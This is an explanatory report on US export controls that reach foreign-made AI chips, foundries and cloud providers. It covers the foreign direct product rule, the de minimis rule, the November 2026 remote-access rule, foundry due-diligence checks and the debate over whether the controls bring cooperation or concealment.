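# Extraterritorial export controls on AI chips, foreign fabs and cloud providers, and whether they bring cooperation or concealment

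## What are these controls, and what would count as cooperation or concealment?

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses.

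These controls apply outside the United States. They still apply to a chip after its sale, and they cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Since 19 November 2026 they have also covered large-scale computing that data centres anywhere provide to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Many of the firms that must obey the controls are therefore foreign firms operating abroad, under governments that never voted for the rules. How well the controls work depends a good deal on whether those firms and governments help to apply them or help to hide the activity they cover.

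### From the designer to the tenant

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Suppose Nvidia, the leading US designer, finishes designing one in California and sends the files to a foundry in Taiwan, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. US law already applies at this step. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so sending design files is an export just as shipping goods is.

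The foundry then forms the circuits on silicon wafers. The resulting chip has never been in the United States, but the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) puts it under US control because the foundry used US technology, software or equipment to make it. A packaging and testing company (OSAT) joins the chip to its memory. Both companies must check whose design they are handling, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries and packagers face a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips, and that since November 2026 they have had fewer ways to rebut it when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

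Next a server maker mounts the accelerators on boards and the boards in racks. A controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made server, so the manufacturer cannot treat the finished machine as a purely local product. Shipping the server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) describes as the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Advanced chips now need a licence for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a raised risk of diversion there to users or uses that the rules do not allow. Sales to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

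The server is now running in a Malaysian data centre, and US law still applies to it. If the operator sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) covers a change of end use as well as end user, so using the server for a new purpose is also a transfer, even if the server stays where it is.

The last party is the tenant, such as an AI developer in Shanghai that rents the servers over the internet, which lawyers call remote access. The tenant receives no chips, software or blueprints, but under the remote-access rule of November 2026, supplying it with computing above a set volume requires a licence. The duty falls on whoever supplies or holds the hardware, not on the tenant. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes an operator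 that had no part in importing the chips.

### Licences, knowledge and the measure of a chip

Each of these steps may require a licence from BIS, depending on the item's classification, destination, end use and end user. BIS decides applications under licence review policies that differ widely, so a licence requirement is not necessarily a ban. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes that year's chip rules, whose policies ranged from a presumption of denial through case-by-case review to a presumption of approval. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* reports that the policy also caps these shipments relative to US volumes.

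Two controls target particular customers. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and in most cases anyone supplying them needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even ordinary industrial parts. The headquarters test applies to any company, listed or not, that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is, so a Shanghai firm's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it operates. The restricted countries are Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in US Country Group D:5. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

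Many of the duties apply only to a supplier with "knowledge" of a forbidden use. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the remote-access rule as going further, by presuming that the exporter has knowledge whenever a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers.

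The rules also need a way to say which chips are powerful and how much computing is a lot. Their unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

An H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same TPP. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a designer cannot lower the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. TPP leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that raises the nominal speed by skipping zeros. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the H100 a TPP of 7,912 because it halves a figure that already excludes sparsity. Both figures are well above the limit of 4,800 that the article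 reports for sales to China.

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of many chips. The remote-access rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H100s at 15,824 each. WilmerHale calls that threshold notably low.

### Why the reach is possible, and why Beijing objects

A law is extraterritorial when a state applies it to conduct outside its territory, often by people who are not its nationals. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do this by attaching to the item instead of the person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells foreign firms in its reexport guidance that a US-origin item remains under the regulations however many times its owners resell it. US agents have no police powers in a Malaysian data center, but BIS can fine a foreign company or bar it from receiving any US exports.

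That threat is stronger when firms have fewer alternatives, and at the top of the AI supply chain they have few. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best data-centre chips of each year and finds that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead, but not enough to cause a major market shift. Nvidia's recent chips depend on manufacturing processes tailored to them at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. IFP, a US think tank, adds in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that successive generations of Nvidia chips compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory, logic and packaging capacity.

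Further down the supply chain are server assemblers, resellers, data centres and tenants, which are numerous and far easier to replace. The US therefore has the most leverage over the few, conspicuous companies higher up, but chips are more likely to be diverted further down, among companies that BIS may never have heard of. The regulations try to address this by making suppliers investigate their customers and their customers' customers.

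The US government justifies the controls on national security grounds. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described the controls of 2022 and 2023 as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The bureau's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop certain foreign actors "from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" to threaten US security and foreign policy. It mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because Executive Order 14434 requires it. The term does not describe what the systems can do.) The stated purpose is wider than keeping chips out of weapons programmes, because the rule also aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries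 of concern to train advanced models at all. The headquarters test does not distinguish a military contractor from a maker of office software, although commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, are exempt.

In November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, quoted by Global News, called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with third countries. "Long-arm jurisdiction" originally meant a court's power over defendants outside its territory, but Chinese officials use it for US laws that bind foreigners abroad. The security rationale does not resolve this complaint. In the Malaysian example, neither the landlord nor the tenant is American and the service is provided entirely outside the United States, so the only link is the origin of the chip.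 Someone who thinks that link is sufficient, because a seller may attach conditions to what it sells, can still see why a government whose companies lose the service regards the conditions as an intrusion.

### Who might cooperate, and what they might do instead

Whether the controls bring cooperation depends on three groups with different interests. Suppliers, including chip designers, foundries and cloud operators, want revenue and fear losing access to US technology. Host governments want investment in data centres and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. AI developers, especially those in China, want computing power.

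All three appear in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power to Chinese firms and that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Global News reports that, according to the US government, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, after BIS had asked for its sales records, and Singapore's police joined US agents in on-site checks. Singapore has since confirmed an inquiry into possible false declarations about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia. Each group needs to be judged on its own evidence because, if the allegations are true, a supplier and a host government cooperated in this case while an intermediary hid the chips' destination.

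Cooperation here means conduct, regardless of motive. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. A government that tightens its own rules to avoid these measures is still cooperating. The table compares the forms of cooperation with the other possible responses.

| Conduct | Breaks a US rule? | Hides facts? | Example |
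|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No | Sometimes | A data centre turns away a tenant that it has no licence to serve |
| Disclosure | No | No | An operator tells its chip supplier who its customers are and who owns them |
| Aligned national controls | No | No | A host government requires its own permit for reexports of AI chips |
| Negotiated restraint | No | Depends on the means of checking | Rival governments agree to limit certain uses of computing |
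| Avoidance | No | Sometimes | A designer brings out a slower chip that stays under the TPP limit |
| Evasion | Yes | Usually | A trader declares a false destination |
| Concealment | Sometimes | Yes | A developer does not reveal which chips trained its model |
| Replacement by domestic products | No | Sometimes | A Chinese developer moves its work to Chinese-made chips |

A firm can comply with the controls and still be secretive, but arguments about them often confuse breaking a rule with hiding a fact. WilmerHale recalls that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. So before 19 November 2026, a Malaysian operator could generally rent a tenth of its servers to a Chinese developer for commercial work without telling anyone the tenant's name. The legal position was less clear for a tenant that took most of the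 capacity. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that an older rule had always required a licence for chips supplied on behalf of a restricted-country company, including one that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

A company can also break the rules openly because it does not know that they apply. LexBlog describes the case of Exyte China, a contractor on a semiconductor plant. According to BIS, it transferred 884 items worth about $2.85 million, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a Beijing subsidiary of the Chinese foundry SMIC. The subsidiary was on the Entity List. Exyte China knew who its customer was, and local Chinese suppliers handled the deliveries, but BIS accepted that the company had not understood that such transactions inside China needed a US licence.

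Secrecy also doesn't reliably reveal a company's motive, because AI companies keep quiet about their hardware to protect themselves from competitors, and did so before any chip controls existed. Concealment would count as an effect of the controls only if it exceeded that ordinary level or began when a rule changed.

It is similarly hard to tell how much replacement is a response to the controls. IFP expects Huawei's output of AI chips to fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak. It also expects Beijing to keep favouring domestic chips whatever Washington decides, through procurement mandates and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. If so, some of the switch to Chinese hardware would have happened without US controls.

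## How can US law reach a chip made entirely abroad?

The United States claims control over foreign-made products either because of the American parts inside them, under the de minimis rule, or because of the American technology and machines used to make them, under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). An AI chip made in a Taiwanese factory may contain almost nothing American, so the United States relies mostly on the FDPR to control chips, and BIS has kept adding versions of that rule since 2020.

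Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, both rules determine only whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the regulations' jurisdiction. The seller of such an item may not need a licence.

### Counting the American parts

The de minimis rule works by value. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this calculation:

US share (%) = value of US-origin controlled content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

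For most destinations, including China, the item stays outside the regulations if the share is 25% or less. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, US content generally counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence, or an exception from one, to go to the product's final destination. The same machine can therefore have different controlled US shares for different destinations, and the seller has to calculate them itself. If a Japanese instrument sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of US electronics that would need a licence for both China and Iran, the share is 20% for each. That puts the instrument under US jurisdiction if it is going to Iran, but not if it is going to China. If the electronics could go to China without a licence, the share for China would be zero.

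For some goods, BIS has set the threshold at zero, so any amount of the specified US content brings them under US control. These goods include powerful foreign-made computers that contain controlled US chips and are bound for certain countries, and foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology. Many chipmaking machines bound for restricted countries are also covered if they contain even one US-origin integrated circuit of a listed kind. Under the remote-access rule, a reexporter likewise cannot rely on the de minimis percentages if it knows that a server with controlled AI chips will go to a data-centre use that the rule restricts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

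Certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, are exempt from the zero threshold if the country that first exported them has put them on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The exemption gives governments a reason to cooperate, because they can keep their manufacturers out of this part of US jurisdiction by adopting matching controls.

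### Tracing how a chip was made

The FDPR is a two-part test. An item meets the first part, on production, if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant also counts if just one "major component" of it is such a product. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. The second part is whether the item is going to a particular country, company or use.

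Most versions of the rule also cover only certain kinds of product. *Out of Control*, a critical comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, treats this limit as a third element, and most of its objections are to versions without it.

Suppose a Shanghai company designs an accelerator and a Taiwanese foundry makes it with American etching machines. The finished module sells for $10,000 and contains $100 of controlled US parts, so its US share is 1%, too low for the de minimis rule to cover it. The FDPR can still apply, because the etching machines are essential to production and embody US technology. That meets the rule's production requirement even though the design and factory are foreign. If the chip's total processing performance is, say, 6,000, it also meets the product requirement of the advanced-computing version of the rule. That version now applies to every destination,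 so the chip is subject to the EAR wherever the foundry sends it.

The foundry then needs a licence to ship the chip to Shanghai. It would still need one to ship the chip to the designer's own data centre in Malaysia, because the requirement also depends on where the company is headquartered.

Suppose the Shanghai company had designed a simple chip for washing machines. The advanced-computing version would not cover it, and the foundry could normally ship it without a licence. If the designer were Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, the foundry would need a licence, because the version BIS wrote for Huawei applies to any kind of product, even an unfinished wafer.

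A buyer cannot tell by looking at a chip which machines etched it. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it sufficient diligence on its own. BIS may also notify an individual company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. It can do this orally if written notice follows within two working days.

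### From military goods to AI chips

According to *Out of Control*, the FDPR dates from 1959 and for six decades covered military items and satellites with little controversy. The older national security version is still in force and applies only to products under national security controls. The table shows the versions BIS has added since. Some are named after numbered footnotes in the Entity List that mark the organisations they apply to.

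| Version | Foreign-made items covered | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|
| National security (the older form) | Items under national security controls | Countries in Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 |
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any item made with specified chip, computer or telecoms technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Advanced computing (2022) | Advanced chips and computers that contain them | China at first, now anywhere |
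| Supercomputer (2022) | Items for supercomputers | China |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | As footnote 1, with encryption technology added | Listed entities, many of them in Chinese AI and supercomputing |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Specified chipmaking machines | Restricted countries |
| Footnote 5 (2024) | Other chipmaking equipment | Listed entities connected with advanced chipmaking |
| Model weights (2025) | Weights of certain advanced AI models | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |

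The decisive change came in 2020, when BIS began to define the controlled item by its buyer and its method of manufacture alone. The case of Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, shows how far this extends. According to *Out of Control*, Seagate lawfully sent machines to its factories in Singapore and used them to coat hard disks. The disk drives were ordinary goods that Seagate could sell almost anywhere. But the machines were a direct product of listed US technology, so selling the drives to Huawei required a licence that Seagate did not have. In April 2023 BIS announced a $300 million penalty.

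In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the method to AI. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that it did so because manufacturers outside the United States made many of the relevant chips using US software, technology or tools. Controls on shipments from US soil alone would have missed those chips. BIS created the advanced-computing and supercomputer versions of the rule for goods bound for China or certain entities there, and widened the Entity List version at the same time.

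Chinese companies could still buy through other countries. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which adjusted the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to many more destinations. It also introduced the headquarters test, which barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the test to those three words. BIS bases its broad reading of the test on the word "for", and Holland & Knight report that this reading also covers chips that such a company buys indirectly.

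The two versions of December 2024 deal with the machines that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained them as a response to China's efforts to build an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry. They cover foreign machines made with US technology, and also foreign machines that contain chips which nobody could have produced without it. This lengthens the chain by a link: US technology goes into a chip factory, a chip from the factory goes into a Japanese or Dutch machine, and the machine becomes subject to US law. The equipment version leaves out machines that BIS has excluded from the underlying licence requirements. (What all this demands of foundries and toolmakers is the subject of the next section.)

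BIS last extended the law's reach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the scheme, but Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing version of the FDPR. BIS removed the separate classification for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and Holland & Knight report that it removed the FDPR version for weights too. An advanced chip made with US tools is therefore subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, but a model trained on it abroad does not become subject to the EAR just because of that chip. BIS has instead used the remote-access rule to try to control who may use the chip.

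### Following people and owners

Some controls apply to people instead of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates specific activities by "US persons" anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain foreign military-intelligence users. In October 2022 it also restricted their support for the development or production of certain chips in China. An American engineer in Shanghai may therefore need a licence to help a chip plant. These restrictions close a gap in the FDPR, because skilled help can be as useful to a new factory as a machine. They also have the strongest legal basis of any of these controls, since states generally accept that a country may regulate its own nationals abroad.

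An Entity List restriction applies to the listed organisation, but a listed company can own subsidiaries that are not on the list. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule to cover them automatically. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule applies to a foreign company if parties on the Entity List, or on certain other US lists, own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Two listed companies with 25% each would be enough. The rule would also extend the FDPR's reach, because a subsidiary could inherit its parent's footnote designation.

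The affiliates rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2025) suspended it for one year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the timing to the trade truce in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

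A fixed ownership percentage is easy to apply but a crude measure of control. *Out of Control* gives the example of a company that is half British-owned, with the other half split among fifty listed firms. The affiliates rule would cover this company even though none of the listed firms could direct it. The rule would not cover a company in which one listed firm held 49% and thousands of small shareholders held the rest, although that firm would probably be in charge and diversion would be more likely.

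### Does the origin of a technology give jurisdiction?

International law lets a state regulate conduct only on certain grounds. *Out of Control* takes its list of these grounds from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a standard American summary. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there, the conduct of its nationals, some conduct that harms its nationals, conduct directed against its security, and a few offenses of universal concern. The origin of a technology is not on the list, so Washington has to justify the FDPR on one of these grounds.

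The United States can claim jurisdiction based on territory, which covers design files that leave California, or nationality, which covers an American engineer in Shanghai. Neither obviously covers a Taiwanese foundry that makes a Chinese company's chip. Jurisdiction based on effects requires a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable link to the United States, and *Out of Control* argues that the chains of causation under the FDPR are too speculative to meet that test. The case is stronger for an AI accelerator than for a disk drive because the uses that worry Washington are easier to foresee, but the harm still depends on what the buyer later does with the chip.

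The remaining ground is security, on which the US government relies. Lawyers call it the protective principle, and its standard examples are espionage, counterfeiting a state's currency and the murder of its officials. *Out of Control* accepts that this principle would support a ban on military goods for military users. It would probably also defer to controls on specific items that a government has identified as threats, even when they apply to a wide range of buyers. On that reasoning, the advanced-computing version is fairly easy to defend, while the versions for footnotes 1 and 4 are vulnerable because they can cover a robot vacuum cleaner or an old laptop. *Out of Control* objects to the footnote 5 version on the same ground, but less convincingly, since BIS wrote that version for chipmaking equipment.

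The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most restrictions on trade but lets a state take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that states may generally define those interests for themselves but must do so in good faith. *Out of Control* argues that the United States failed this standard when it exchanged the affiliates rule for rare earths, which suggested an economic purpose. The exchange is awkward for Washington but does not prove bad faith, because a government can believe that a measure protects its security and still give it up for something it needs more, and rare earths also have military uses.

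Foreign governments have a simpler reason to object. If a government accepts that an American machine in a local factory gives Washington a say in the factory's sales, Washington keeps that say for as long as the machine lasts. Any other country that supplies equipment could make the same claim, and a manufacturer might then have to satisfy several foreign governments about one product. European governments resisted similar US claims in 1982, in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. China has raised similar objections to "long-arm jurisdiction" and has since passed laws to counter such claims.

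The US government maintains that it is entitled to judge its own security needs, and that bodies such as the World Trade Organization should not second-guess a state's judgment of them. In domestic law, it relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security interprets the act's purpose as including restrictions on the products of US technology that others could use against US security. The act mentions foreign persons, but it authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". *Out of Control* argues that these words presuppose jurisdiction and cannot create it.

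The remote-access rule is more open to this kind of challenge because it also affects a service that non-US companies provide. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given the agency power over remote access through cloud computing. Congress has not passed the bill, so the firm considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

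A court may never settle the matter. *Out of Control* finds little prospect of a resolution in any of the possible forums. The International Court of Justice could hear a foreign government's complaint only if the United States consented. A World Trade Organization panel could also hear one, but the United States could suspend an adverse ruling indefinitely by appealing, because it has blocked appointments to the appeals body. US courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. In 2022 a federal appeals court read the 2018 act broadly in a case about a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over human rights, although the court was ruling only on a preliminary injunction.

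### Why firms obey a contested rule

A foreign company that rejects the legal argument still risks penalties if it defies the rules. BIS can impose fines and export bans, and Seagate settled the case that BIS brought against it. US prosecutors also claim the power to bring criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, and the authorities can seize property that the company keeps in the United States.

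For an advanced foundry, losing US supply would probably be worse than a fine. Its machines need spare parts, software and maintenance for as long as they run, and some of these come only from American firms. The foundry could also lose sales, because the leading designers of AI chips are American. Banks, insurers and investors with business in the United States have their own reasons to avoid a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has cut off. The foundry's other suppliers also have reason to comply, because BIS applies its denial orders, which exclude a company from trade in controlled items, to foreign persons as well as Americans. A Japanese supplier that ignored such an order could lose access too.

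These penalties have less force against a company that can do without American goods. *Out of Control* describes a manufacturer that has already built its factory, needs nothing more from the United States and owns no property within US reach. Such a company could ignore a US ruling unless its own government enforced it. The comment argues that more companies will try to reach this position if US rules remain broad and unpredictable, but it has no data on companies that have done so. A maker of simple electronics might manage it, but an advanced foundry would find it much harder because it has to keep buying new machines and servicing old ones.

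## What must foreign chipmakers and toolmakers do?

A foundry that depends on American machines has to know what it is making and for whom, but its customer has most of that information. The customer supplies the design, says how fast the chip will be, and often sends the finished dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) to another company for packaging. A customer that wants a controlled AI chip without a licence can give the foundry false performance figures or order through a company that hides the real buyer. Similarly, a toolmaker cannot tell from a machine alone what its buyer will make with it.

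In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical". It reported that organisations in China and elsewhere kept trying to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A companion rule put 16 organisations on the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS also rewrote the checks that foundries must make, partly because companies had asked for clearer instructions.

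### Why the old warning sign failed

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate. If it could not settle its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

This test missed too many powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know how powerful its chips were. Its contract could forbid it from analysing the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

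The 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that the manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which generation of manufacturing process, or node, it used. It can also work with the packager to estimate how many transistors the final product contains.

### How the January 2025 rule works

Under the rule, a foundry or packager that wants to ship a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) must start by presuming that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it was made at the 16/14-nanometre node or a more advanced one. The same presumption covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. It matters mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or packager, and it does not apply to finished computers.

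That starting point is very broad. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* points out that 16 nm and 14 nm processes are about ten years old and that phones, televisions and cars contain chips made with them. The rule therefore includes three ways to release such chips, one based on the designer and two based on the transistor count.

A foundry can ship without further proof if the designer is on BIS's list of "approved" designers. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but also Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. Other companies can apply by disclosing their ownership and committing to keep records. A committee of US agencies then examines their compliance history, their ability to prevent diversion and their home country's export controls. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement or prevent a later application.

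Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country cannot join the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they could come under significant pressure to give foundries inaccurate information. The exclusion therefore applies even to companies with a spotless record.

BIS created the "authorized" designer as a temporary category for companies it had not yet vetted. These companies must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in US Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are largely US partners in export control. They must have no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country, and they must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. A further requirement, that they have applied for approved status, was due to start on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved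 that date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. After that date, an applicant counts as authorized for only 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the transistor count can still release the chip. The rule estimates the count for each die as follows:

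approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, even if the designer uses fewer. A foundry can therefore make the estimate without reading the design, and a customer cannot lower it by misdescribing the circuit. The packager then adds up the estimates for all the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as having 20 billion transistors, and two such dies in one package count as having 40 billion.

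The presumption does not apply if the chip's finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS accepts the foundry's count if the foundry packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries, since it then knows what is in the package. Otherwise BIS accepts a count from one of 24 approved packagers, which include TSMC, Samsung and the American company Amkor. A chip over the limit is not necessarily controlled, because an approved designer can still attest to its actual performance.

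Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumptively controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report names the designer, lists the products and quantities sold, and includes a know-your-customer form. The form includes questions such as whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign it must investigate before going ahead. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while designers and packagers are far more numerous. Foundries stop reporting on a designer once it wins approval.

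A designer's status matters even when its chip is clearly controlled. Such a chip may have to cross several borders before it is finished. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets private companies outside the restricted countries receive it without a licence for development, production or storage, provided they have no parent company in a restricted country. For data-centre chips, the January 2025 rule limited this exception to those from approved or authorized designers.

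### The routes that closed in November 2026

The remote-access rule kept the presumption, but many designers can no longer use either transistor-count route. National Law Review explains that the change applies to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The foundry has to check both locations, since either one can disqualify the designer from using the routes.

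The Bureau of Industry and Security says the purpose is to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the scheme that the change is meant to stop. Chinese investors set up a disguised company in South-East Asia, which then orders AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces that stay under the transistor limit. But small designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes, and 이 reports concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, six of which are on the approved list, could lose business.

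BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for controlled data-centre chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. The 2025 foundry rule had relied on the licence requirement in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule to apply worldwide, but the new requirement does not depend on that rule.

Holland & Knight note that Israel is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorized, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS has not accused these companies of helping China, but they have lost time compared with companies in Taiwan or eligible partner countries, which can keep their foundries supplied while they apply.

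Suppose a start-up in Malaysia that is neither approved nor authorized designs a driver-assistance chip. A Taiwanese foundry makes it on a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. The die measures 100 square millimetres, so it counts as having 9 billion transistors. The package contains one die and no HBM.

Before 19 November 2026, the foundry had to presume that this was a data-centre chip because of the process used to make it. But it could package the chip in Taiwan, attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and ship it without the licence that a data-centre chip would need. That attestation now has no effect. The foundry needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere unless BIS approves the start-up, even though the chip has less than a third of the permitted transistors.

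If a Shanghai company bought the start-up, approval would be impossible and a licence would be the only option. If the founders had set up in Taiwan, with no parent company in a restricted country, they could become authorized by giving the foundry the required information. The foundry could also still use the transistor count.

For designers in the listed countries, the test has thus shifted from the chip's specifications to the customer's identity. A company with a Chinese parent and a modest chip could previously tell the truth about both and still find a foundry. Now its ownership alone can shut it out of advanced manufacturing. It therefore has less reason to lie about its chip's transistors and more reason to hide its owners, and ownership can be harder for a foundry to verify than die area.

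### How TSMC has applied the change

TSMC appears to have acted at once. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, says the company ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Being made at 28 nm does not by itself bring a chip under the presumption, so if the report is right, TSMC's conditions are stricter than the presumption requires.

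In its guidance, TSMC also asks staff to look more closely at a customer's parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. According to The Straits Times, the closer checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. The rule treats designers from many of these places as less likely to mislead a foundry, but TSMC evidently does not consider an address there sufficient on its own.

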